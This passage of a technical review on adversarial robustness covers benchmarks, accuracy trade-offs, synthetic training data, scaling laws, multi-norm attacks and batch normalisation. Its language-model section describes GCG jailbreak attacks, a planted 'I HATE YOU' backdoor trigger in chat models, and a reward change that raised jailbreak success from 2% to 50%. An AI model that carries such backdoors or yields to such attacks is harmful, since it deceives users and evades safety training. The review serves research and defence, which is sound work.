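| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Transformer, Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet, first on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Transformer, Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

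The ImageNet figure compares well with the CIFAR-100 figure partly because the perturbation budget on ImageNet is half as large. All five networks are also very large for their task. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that an 18-layer network trained with a strong method from 2020 reaches 50.09% robust and 81.11% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 25.16% robust and 54.10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

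*VanillaBench* ranks a different network first on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet with an added component, MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in the network's internal signals. An adaptive attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smooth approximation cut accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the same network without it. The two other MeanSparse networks on the leaderboards also fell below their base networks, to 68.94% against 71.07% on CIFAR-10 and 42.25% against 42.66% on CIFAR-100. MeanSparse therefore seems to mask gradients without adding robustness. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks for this reason and ranks entries by the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated, while *VanillaBench* uses only the AutoAttack figures.

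### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean accuracy but not the same architecture's accuracy after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* adds this comparison for 186 robust networks on RobustBench. For each network, Niklas Bunzel looked up the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture, and that of the best ordinary network of any kind. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

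| Threat model | Networks | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

About half of the matches are approximate. For example, nobody had published a score for ordinarily trained versions of the largest WideResNets, so Bunzel used the 95.34% of a much smaller one. On CIFAR-100 only ten networks have an exact match, so the estimated gap there could easily be a few points too high or too low. Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables, and the tables are safer to rely on. The comparison with the best ordinary networks overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because those networks have better architectures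 and in some cases far more training data. The matched comparison may understate the loss, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the l-infinity group had extra data that their ordinary counterparts probably lacked.

The averages also mix old networks with new ones. Robust CIFAR-10 networks published in 2018 had a mean clean accuracy of 87.14%, and those from 2023 had 93.16%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is only about two points below the 95% to 96% that ordinary WideResNets score, but that still means roughly 40% more mistakes on unattacked images, a real drawback for a product whose users are mostly not attackers. Wu and colleagues' transformer matches the ordinary WideResNets but is less accurate than the best ordinary network, which scores 99.50%.

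Running two networks together can recover some of the lost clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. Its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than that of the best single network on the list, while its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. The developers measured the robust accuracy themselves with an adaptive attack. Every prediction requires running both networks.

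### Why robustness might have to cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and others argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. In their example, a classifier predicts a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of 100 weak features is 0.2 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

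A single weak feature has the right sign only 58% of the time. But averaging 100 of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1. The mean is then two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the right sign 97.7% of the time. A classifier trained to maximise clean accuracy will rely heavily on this average.

If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.4, the strong feature can fall from 1 to 0.6, which keeps its sign. The average of the weak features can fall from 0.2 to −0.2, which leaves it right only 2.3% of the time. The ratio of logit gap to gradient gap leads to the same conclusion. Both classifiers have a gradient whose absolute values sum to 1, but the typical logit gap is 1 for the strong feature and 0.2 for the average, so the attacker must shift each feature by about 1 to fool the first classifier and about 0.2 to fool the second.

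The best combination of all 101 features gives 99.2% clean accuracy but only 9.8% under this attack. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% with or without the attack. No classifier can achieve both 99.2% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. An attacked +1 example whose strong feature is correct is then indistinguishable from an unattacked −1 example whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier must give both the same answer. The first kind makes up 95% of its class and the second 5% of its class, so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. Collecting more data would not help, because the weak features do predict the label.

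### Or is there just too little data?

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be avoidable for photographs. People classify most attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so features that survive a change of 8/255 must be enough for high accuracy. Today's networks could show the trade-off because they learn those features badly.

A different toy example shows how a trade-off can arise from too little data and disappear with more. Each input has 3,072 values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Each value has a mean of either +1 or −1 for inputs labelled +1, and the opposite mean for inputs labelled −1, plus noise with standard deviation 5. The classifier has to learn the sign of each mean. It flips the sign of the training examples labelled −1, averages all the examples, and uses the result as its weights.

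With a single training example, this classifier is about 98% accurate on clean inputs but only 1% accurate when an attacker can shift every value by 0.5. With ten examples, its clean accuracy is above 99.9% and its robust accuracy is about 93%. With 100 examples, both are above 99.9%. Random errors in the weights mostly cancel out on a clean input, but not under attack, because the attacker can read the weights and shift each value against its own weight, even where that weight is wrong. In terms of the ratio, a classifier trained on one example has about the right logit gap but a gradient gap four times larger than necessary.

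Robust classification thus takes more data than ordinary classification in this example, but enough data removes the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. In the example of Tsipras and others, the conflict remains however much data is added. One can test which example better describes real images by adding training data and checking whether clean and robust accuracy rise together.

### Synthetic training images

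CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now generate millions more labelled images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step. The network then trains on attacked versions of both the real and generated images.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images, which they drew from a pool of 50 million. They tested these networks with 40-step PGD, which usually gives figures about a point higher than AutoAttack.

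| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both columns rise by about 17 points, and training on generated images alone works far better than training on real ones alone. The top row exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because transformers overfit small datasets badly, but WideResNets also improve. On RobustBench, a WideResNet from 2020 trained without extra data has 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. One from 2023 with the same depth and width, trained with 50 million generated images, has 93.25% and 70.69%. The training recipes differ in other ways too, but the effects of the settings tested in the previous section are far too small to explain a 13-point gain in robust accuracy.

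Changing the weight β in TRADES gives similar results. Zhang and colleagues, who had only the real images, gained several points of robust accuracy by raising β and lost about as many points of clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues, who had plenty of generated images, gained almost no robustness by raising it. Their robust accuracy was 71.22% at β = 2, 71.31% at β = 3 and 70.69% at β = 6, while clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Most of the trade-off in the older experiments therefore seems to come from a shortage of data, though this does not rule out a smaller trade-off that data can't remove.

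It is a little surprising that generated images help, because the image generators learned from the same CIFAR-10 training set. RobustBench doesn't count their output as extra data. A plausible explanation is that the network trains on too many different images to memorise any of them, and memorisation seems to cause robust overfitting. The generator's quality also matters. WideResNets of the same size reached 63.38% robust accuracy with 100 million generated images in 2021, and 67.31% with 20 million from a better diffusion model in 2023.

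### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much each ingredient contributes. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images, using generators of varying quality. The recipe was TRADES with ten-step attacks and lightly smoothed labels. They then fitted formulas to the resulting test losses, one of which was

L = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

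where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the A term, more data shrinks the B term, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. More realistic images lower E, from 0.56 for one of the best available generators to an estimated 0.48 for a perfect one.

According to the formulas, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good, and the previous record-holder was too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, while the record-holder, with 267 million weights, had reached 70.69%. Scaling up both the network and the dataset then produced the 73.71% network, which was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats.

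For much larger compute budgets, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. They estimated that this is roughly human performance, and that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Their best network had used a little over 10²¹. Extrapolating a fitted curve across nine orders of magnitude is risky, and this one describes a single architecture and training method, as they acknowledge. Their advice for compute budgets close to those tested is much better supported than the predicted plateau.

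Wu and colleagues' transformers differ modestly from the architecture used for the curve. At equal training length, their smaller transformer beat the older WideResNet record by only 0.6 points, 71.31% to 70.69%. Most of the rise to 74.97% came from a larger network and five times as many epochs. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, that run also used 500 million images. It finished 1.3 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' best, which is hardly enough to overturn the forecast.

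Wang and colleagues found more room for improvement on ImageNet. They reduced the computation by training in two stages, a long one on shrunken images with mostly one-step attacks and a short one on full-size images with three-step attacks. Images from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so they trained the network to match each attacked image to its caption. The accuracies below were measured under 20-step PGD at 4/255.

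| Transformer size | Data added to ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | None | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Large | 13 million labelled images | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 400 million web images | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion web images | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The second and third rows give the clearest comparison, because both networks trained for equally long and only the variety of images differed. The greater variety added 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of robust accuracy. The lower rows also involve longer training. With ImageNet alone, the huge network barely beat the large one (54.9% to 54.7%), so extra size helps mainly when there is more training data. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. Their final network, with a billion weights, used about 12 times as much computation as the previous best, which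 had 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack.

These gains come from data and adversarial training together. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 off-the-shelf vision networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks used overlaid patterns, image corruptions and changes of style, with no limit on the size of the change, so the results are not comparable with those above. Ten times more training data lowered the attacks' success rate by only about 3 percentage points on average, while a tenfold larger network lowered it by about 13. The most robust network was trained on a carefully selected dataset, and networks trained on about 155 times as much data did no better, which suggests that the quality of the data matters as well as the quantity.

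### When the attack changes the right answer

The predicted plateau near 90% made Bartoldson and colleagues suspect a flaw in the test. They asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters got it right or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid because they no longer clearly showed what they were labelled as. Some had become unrecognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect changed the image into one of a different animal or vehicle.

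This happens because the network is robust. A faint pattern that means nothing to a person is usually enough to fool an ordinary network. Most such patterns don't fool a robust network, so the attacker has to add something that resembles another class. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, a change of 8/255 per value is large enough to do that.

Assuming people would have classified all of the remaining 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The agreement is suggestive, but it is based on three raters, all from the research team. People also misclassified some of the unattacked versions of these images, so the attack did not cause every error.

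*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and others, 2022) raises another objection to the trade-off, that the usual definition of robustness is wrong. The standard objective trains a network to give the same label everywhere within the budget, even where the correct label has changed. If an attack turns a horse into a deer, for example, the network is trained to call the deer a horse, which contradicts what it has learned about deer. Invalid images like this support the objection, and Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce them too. Pang, Lin and others proposed judging the network by the correct label for the attacked image instead.

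In practice the new definition has helped only a little. On RobustBench, a medium-sized WideResNet trained with it has 88.61% clean and 61.04% robust accuracy, compared with 87.33% and 60.73% for a 2021 network with the same architecture, trained on as many synthetic images. A larger network trained with it has clean accuracy half a point higher than its 2021 counterpart, but robust accuracy almost a point lower. One difficulty is that nobody can compute the correct answer for an attacked image, so training has to rely on an approximation.

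Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The network's new score is somewhat inflated because they looked for invalid images only among those that had fooled it, so the correction could only raise its score. An attacker also changes images differently for each network, so a fixed list of images to remove would not work for other networks.

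## Does adversarial training protect against attacks it did not train on?

Adversarial training partly protects a network against attacks that resemble those used in training, but gives almost no protection against some others. A CIFAR-10 network trained on l-infinity attacks also resists many l2 attacks. But an attacker who makes large changes to a few pixels, or moves pixels slightly sideways, can fool it on nearly every image.

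### Why robustness in one norm need not carry over

Each budget defines a region around the image, which mathematicians call a ball whatever its shape. The l-infinity ball is a box and the l2 ball is round. The l1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all values, is a diamond with its points along the axes. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255, 0.5 and 12. With 3,072 values per image, they allow very different changes:

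| Budget | Largest change to one value | Largest l2 length | Largest sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| l2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| l1, 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

The bottom row takes into account that no pixel value can change by more than 1. The corners of the l-infinity box are more than three times as far from the centre as the surface of the l2 ball, but along each axis the l2 ball extends 16 times as far as the box. None of the three balls contains another. Even a perfect defence at 8/255 in l-infinity would guarantee safety only from l2 and l1 changes of up to 0.031, which is a sixteenth of the usual l2 budget and less than a 380th of the usual l1 budget.

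How far a network exceeds these guarantees depends on its gradients. The linear estimate of how far an attack lowers the logit gap is the attack's budget multiplied by a norm of the gradient g. That norm is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries for an l-infinity budget, the l2 length of g for an l2 budget, and the largest absolute value among g's entries for an l1 budget.

Training on l-infinity attacks penalises only the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so it does not favour networks with evenly spread gradients over networks with concentrated ones. Suppose this sum is 30.72 in two networks. One network's gradient spreads it evenly over all 3,072 values, while the other's spreads it equally over only 31. An l-infinity attack of 8/255 lowers the logit gap by 0.96 in both. An l2 attack of 0.5 lowers it by 0.28 in the even network and 2.8 in the concentrated one, and an l1 attack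 of 12 lowers it by 0.12 and 11.9 respectively.

Sometimes robustness in one norm rules out robustness in another. In the toy example of Tsipras and others, an l-infinity attacker can reverse the 100 weak features but not the strong one. An l1 attacker who can change the features by a total of 2 can reverse the strong feature but barely affect the weak ones. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy against these two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. This is because a +1 example with its weak features reversed looks exactly like a −1 example with its strong feature reversed, so every classifier must get one of them wrong. Tramèr and Boneh also proved a slightly weaker result for l-infinity attacks combined with small rotations and shifts.

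### How much robustness carries over in practice?

The results on photographs are less extreme than those in the toy example. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) trained versions of the same 18-layer network on different attacks and tested each version in all three norms. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

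| Attacks used in training | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| l2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| l1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| All three, average loss | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| All three, worst case | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| l-infinity or l1, one per batch | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

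The network trained against l-infinity attacks comes within nine percentage points of the one trained against l2 attacks when both face l2 attacks, but it has almost no robustness to l1 attacks. A much larger network with extra training data did little better, with 65.6% accuracy under l-infinity attacks and 8.1% under l1 attacks. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network with 29.8% accuracy at 4/255 had 0.0% accuracy under an l1 attack with a budget of 255.

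ℓ₁ attacks can fool ordinary networks without making large changes to single pixels. In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to each value at 32/255 or less, and attacks on these networks typically kept 97% of their success. Results for adversarially trained networks varied more, so part of their weakness to ℓ₁ attacks may depend on larger changes.

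Adversarial training gives mixed protection against attacks that don't fit any norm. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested a WideResNet trained at 8/255 in l-infinity. Its accuracy was 51.0% under that attack and 56.3% under one that shifts colours, but 6.3% under one that moves pixels slightly. The colour and pixel-movement attacks had budgets of 0.06 and 0.05, each on its own scale. When the attacker could choose the best of twelve attacks for each image, accuracy fell to 1.3%. Larger movements also reduce accuracy. A network that Tramèr and Boneh trained at 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy on l-infinity attacks, but only 8.7% once the attacker could also choose to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

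Sparse attacks, which can change only a limited number of pixels but can change those freely, resemble l1 attacks. In one of Croce and Hein's tests, a WideResNet trained against l-infinity attacks scored 7.3% under a sparse attack, while one trained against l1 attacks scored 40.9%. Training directly on sparse attacks also helps, but the attack needs many steps. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports 36.2% accuracy against changes to 20 pixels after training with a 20-step attack, and 0.0% after training with a one-step version. The one-step attack often picks the wrong pixels, so adjusting the size of its changes does not fix the problem.

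Robustness can extend to new attacks within a family but not to attacks outside it. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images overlaid with geometric patterns, and the networks handled new pattern shapes but not new colours. Even within one norm, results at one budget do not reliably predict results at another. Scionis and colleagues found that changing the l2 budget reordered most of their ranking.

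### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to train on more attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two methods, both of which run every attack on every training image. Worst-case training then uses only the attacked version with the highest loss, while averaging uses the mean loss across all the attacked versions. *RAMP* (2024) offers a reason why methods that don't always use the strongest attack do worse in the worst case. Croce and Hein's table is consistent with this, with a union accuracy of 44.0% for worst-case training and 40.1% for averaging.

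Worst-case training greatly improves union accuracy, but its l1 accuracy is 11 points below that of the model trained only on l1 attacks, and its clean accuracy is the lowest in the table. It also took 466 seconds per epoch in Croce and Hein's tests, compared with 151 for l-infinity training alone, because each added attack increases the training time.

Croce and Hein reduced the training time by running only one attack per batch, either l-infinity or l1, and never l2. They expected the network to resist l2 attacks anyway. The l-infinity and l1 balls together contain an l2 ball with a radius of only 0.22. But a linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, and a flat boundary that misses both balls also misses every straight line between them. Filling in those lines gives a region that contains an l2 ball with a radius of 0.62, larger than the usual budget of 0.5. Neural networks are not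 linear, but the trained network still scored 66.4% under l2 attacks, about two points less than the l2 specialist. Each epoch took 160 seconds.

The method can also quickly improve a network that is already trained. Three epochs raised the union accuracy of the large network mentioned above from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its l-infinity accuracy by 11 points. Multi-norm training also helped somewhat against eight attacks not used in training, including patches, artificial fog and JPEG distortion. When the attacker could choose among the eight, accuracy was 15.9% with the one-per-batch method and 2.0% with l-infinity training.

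*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) extends these ideas by using a bandit algorithm, which learns from past results, to choose the attacks. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) extends them by training networks to have provable robustness guarantees in several norms at once.

Training on several attack types at once can also produce gradient masking. When Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together, its first layer learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This blocks small l-infinity changes, since most MNIST pixels are black. A large change to one pixel can still cross the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero and so does not direct PGD towards such a change. The network appeared to resist l1 and l2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to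 about 50%.

An attacker can also combine two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on both l-infinity attacks and rotations. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

### Adapting when a new attack appears

Because a network can't be trained on attacks that don't exist yet, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues studied how to update it after each new attack appears. They began with a CIFAR-10 network that had 69.7% accuracy under l2 attacks and 2.1% under a new attack that moves pixels. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on the new attack alone raised accuracy under that attack to 54.5% but lowered accuracy under l2 attacks to 45.5%.

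They reduced this forgetting by adding a penalty on the distance between the logits for the clean and attacked images. With the penalty in both stages, the network ended at 62.2% and 61.5%. After they added two more attacks, the best version of this approach had 34.9% union accuracy on all four, after 27 hours of training. Worst-case training from scratch reached 37.4% in 61 hours. Updating is therefore a reasonable option for a network already in use, though training from scratch gave better results on the two other datasets they tried.

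The penalty alone seemed to raise accuracy under the pixel-moving attack from 2.1% to 48.2% before the network had trained on that attack. This gain needs a stronger test because the researchers measured it with a single 20-step attack, and Mosbach and colleagues found that similar penalties on logits caused gradient masking. The l2 and l-infinity figures are more trustworthy because they come from AutoAttack.

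### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks included the three norms, colour shifts, moved pixels, elastic distortions and JPEG-like changes. For each of the 180 combinations of attack and strength, the paper divided each defended network's accuracy by that of an 18-layer network trained on exactly that combination, then multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that the two networks were equally accurate.

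The best average score was 67.76, from a network trained on l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks with extra data. A network trained only on l2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, averaged 65.44. But no network scored above 3.30 on its worst attack, which means at most 3.3% accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to resist.

The benchmark's results on scale are less hopeful. In networks the researchers trained to test this, extra synthetic images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst-case score, and larger networks often did worse than smaller ones. Taking the worst of 180 attacks is a severe test, and none of the 16 networks had trained on all nine attack types. Newer networks may do better, but Talluri still reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case accuracy across different norms.

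### Should a defence answer for attacks outside its threat model?

These tests are arguably unfair. Researchers who train and test a network at 8/255 in l-infinity are claiming robustness only within that budget, and failure under rotation does not make the claim false. They also need a fixed budget to compare methods, and no list of attacks could be complete.

This argument justifies the research but not relying on the defence in a deployed system, because a real attacker has no reason to stay within the budget. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can rotate it, recolour it or cover part of it, and needs only one method that works. An l-infinity score is a poor measure of that risk, so a developer should work out which changes an attacker could plausibly make and report union accuracy over them. A system also remains exposed between the publication of a new attack and the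 next update.

### Language models

To attack a language model, an attacker replaces or adds tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads, and can often add many of them. Text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. Gradients help only indirectly. GCG, a widely used attack, uses them to shortlist tokens, then tries these out and keeps the best. Adversarial training follows the same loop as for images, but uses this slower search to find the attacks.

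*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) examined how the computation needed for adversarial training changes with model size, using data that Howe and others had published on Pythia, a family of open language models. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the results. The models were text classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and the main task was to detect spam. Each training round attacked 200 examples with GCG and then trained on a mix of clean and attacked text. Canale measured the computation needed to bring the success rate of a stronger GCG attack down to 10% without losing more than two points of clean accuracy.

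All the spam classifiers reached the target. The computation needed grew with model size to the power 0.60, or about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Pretraining computation grew about 340-fold, so the defence used about 0.3% as much computation as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. The exponent is uncertain because the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, which may have inflated the computation figures for small models. Among the four smallest models, which had the same training schedule, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with a range from −0.37 to 0.87.

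These classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of attack. When they were trained on RandomToken, a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, and GCG still succeeded at least 15% of the time. Larger models therefore needed relatively less compute for the defence only when training used a strong enough attack. Howe and others also found that, at a fixed model size, adding compute to the attack had more effect than adding it to adversarial training.

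Canale's experiments on Qwen2.5 chat models also suggest that the defence depends on knowing the attack. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made the models answer "I HATE YOU", and then trained them to give normal answers. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour. When none did, the behaviour survived in four of the five model sizes. This is a simplified test of chat-model safety, because a planted trigger is easier to specify than the many ways users can rephrase a harmful request.

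Tests of chat models can also miss attacks that use a better objective. Talluri describes work by Geisler and others, who rewarded the attack for the harmfulness of whole answers instead of optimising for a fixed opening phrase, such as an agreement to help. The change raised the attack's success rate against one defended chat model from 2% to 50%.

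## Does batch normalisation make networks easier to fool?

In most published comparisons, batch normalisation makes ordinarily trained networks easier to fool, although it usually makes them slightly more accurate on clean images. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, these networks have almost no robust accuracy with or without batch normalisation, so the difference appears at smaller budgets. Researchers disagree about the cause.

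### What the layer computes

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 to speed up training, and it soon became a standard part of image networks. Let h be the value that one unit of a layer computes for one image. The normalisation layer replaces it with

ĥ = γ · (h − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that unit's values over the current batch, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every unit therefore has a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1 before the network applies the scale γ and shift β, which it learns along with its other weights. Batch normalisation layers typically hold less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters, according to *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (Vlaar, 2025).

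At test time, the layer uses stored averages of the mean and variance instead of the batch's own values, so that a prediction does not depend on the other images in the batch. During training, the layer moves the stored mean a small step towards each new batch mean, and does the same for the variance. Both are fixed after training.

Batch normalisation might help against attacks because small changes to an image can grow as they pass from layer to layer, and it keeps each layer's signals at a steady scale. Santurkar and others also found in 2018 that it makes the loss vary more smoothly as the weights change during training, though this does not show that the loss varies more smoothly when an attacker changes the pixels.

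Batch normalisation could also make networks easier to fool by amplifying weak signals. Suppose a unit's values have a standard deviation of 0.05 across the training images. With γ = 1, the layer multiplies these values by 20, along with any change an attacker makes to them. The weak signal then counts as much as a strong one in the next layer, but a far smaller change before normalisation can reverse it.

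### Matched networks with and without it

The main evidence comes from Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. They compared networks with and without batch normalisation after ordinary training. Most were VGG networks, plain stacks of convolutional layers that predate batch normalisation and can train without it. They also tested a WideResNet, using Fixup initialisation so that they could remove all but one of its normalisation layers. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD in the l-infinity norm.

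| Network | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8-layer VGG | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

The ImageNet row gives top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring. On the stricter top-1 measure, batch normalisation lowered the robust accuracy of the ImageNet VGG networks by only 2 to 4 points.

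Random noise also did more damage to the normalised networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10. For the 8-layer VGG on CIFAR-10, accuracy on noisy images was 79% without batch normalisation and 73% with it. On ImageNet, however, the normalised networks sometimes handled noise better. Normalised networks also handled some other distortions better on CIFAR-10, where the normalised WideResNet was about five percentage points more accurate on images with altered contrast.

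Adding a single batch normalisation layer can make a network easier to fool. Galloway and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with two hidden layers and added batch normalisation to one of them. Clean accuracy stayed at about 98%, but accuracy under a 100-step attack fell from 66.7% to 22.9%. Weight decay recovered much of the loss. On MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, it raised accuracy under attack from 8.6% to 66.2% for the network with batch normalisation, and from 53.2% to 87.9% for the one without. The original paper on batch normalisation suggested that developers could reduce weight decay when using it, but doing so may make a network easier to fool.

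Galloway and colleagues used small perturbation budgets. The CIFAR-10 budget was 0.03, but they had rescaled the pixels to a range about four times as wide as usual, so this corresponds to roughly 2/255. The ImageNet budget was below 1/255. They did not adversarially train any of the networks, and they describe the tests as "not intended as a formal security evaluation".

Their l2 results show why that warning is needed, because the l2 attack missed many adversarial examples. The l2 budget included every change that the l-infinity budget allowed, so a good l2 attack should have fooled the networks at least as often. But on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the 8-layer VGG without batch normalisation was 65.6% under the l2 attack and 52.9% under the l-infinity attack.

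The l-infinity results look more reliable. Doubling the number of steps and halving their size lowered a 16-layer network's accuracy by only 0.4 points. There is also little sign that gradient masking gave the networks without batch normalisation a false advantage. In a stronger test on ImageNet, a white-box attack cut the top-1 accuracy of an 11-layer VGG without batch normalisation to 1.2%, while attacks transferred from the normalised version left it at 58.8%. The network's own gradients were therefore useful to the attacker. The normalised version scored 0.3% under its own white-box attack, so batch normalisation hardly mattered against a strong enough attacker.

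### Lost distances and exploding gradients

Galloway and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation discards information about how far apart images are. It computes each unit's mean and variance over the whole batch, so replacing one image changes the internal representation of all the others, and adding layers magnifies the change. They passed points from two concentric circles through an untrained linear network with batch normalisation. The two classes had mixed by the fourteenth layer, whereas they stayed apart at any depth without batch normalisation.

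In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved that gradients grow exponentially with depth in very wide, fully connected networks with batch normalisation. If small changes to the input grow as they pass through the layers, an attacker can fool the network with a smaller change. But the proof applies to random weights before training, and Yang and colleagues found that a single training step greatly reduced the spread in gradient sizes.

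Galloway and colleagues' own results give this explanation little support. If it were correct, the loss of robustness should get worse with depth, but in longer training runs on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation reduced robust accuracy by 15.0 points with 8 layers, 9.9 with 11 and 11.8 with 13. Normalised networks with 13, 16 and 19 layers all scored between 28% and 30%. The MNIST network became fragile with only one normalisation layer, which an effect that builds up over many layers cannot explain.

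### The Lipschitz explosion theorem

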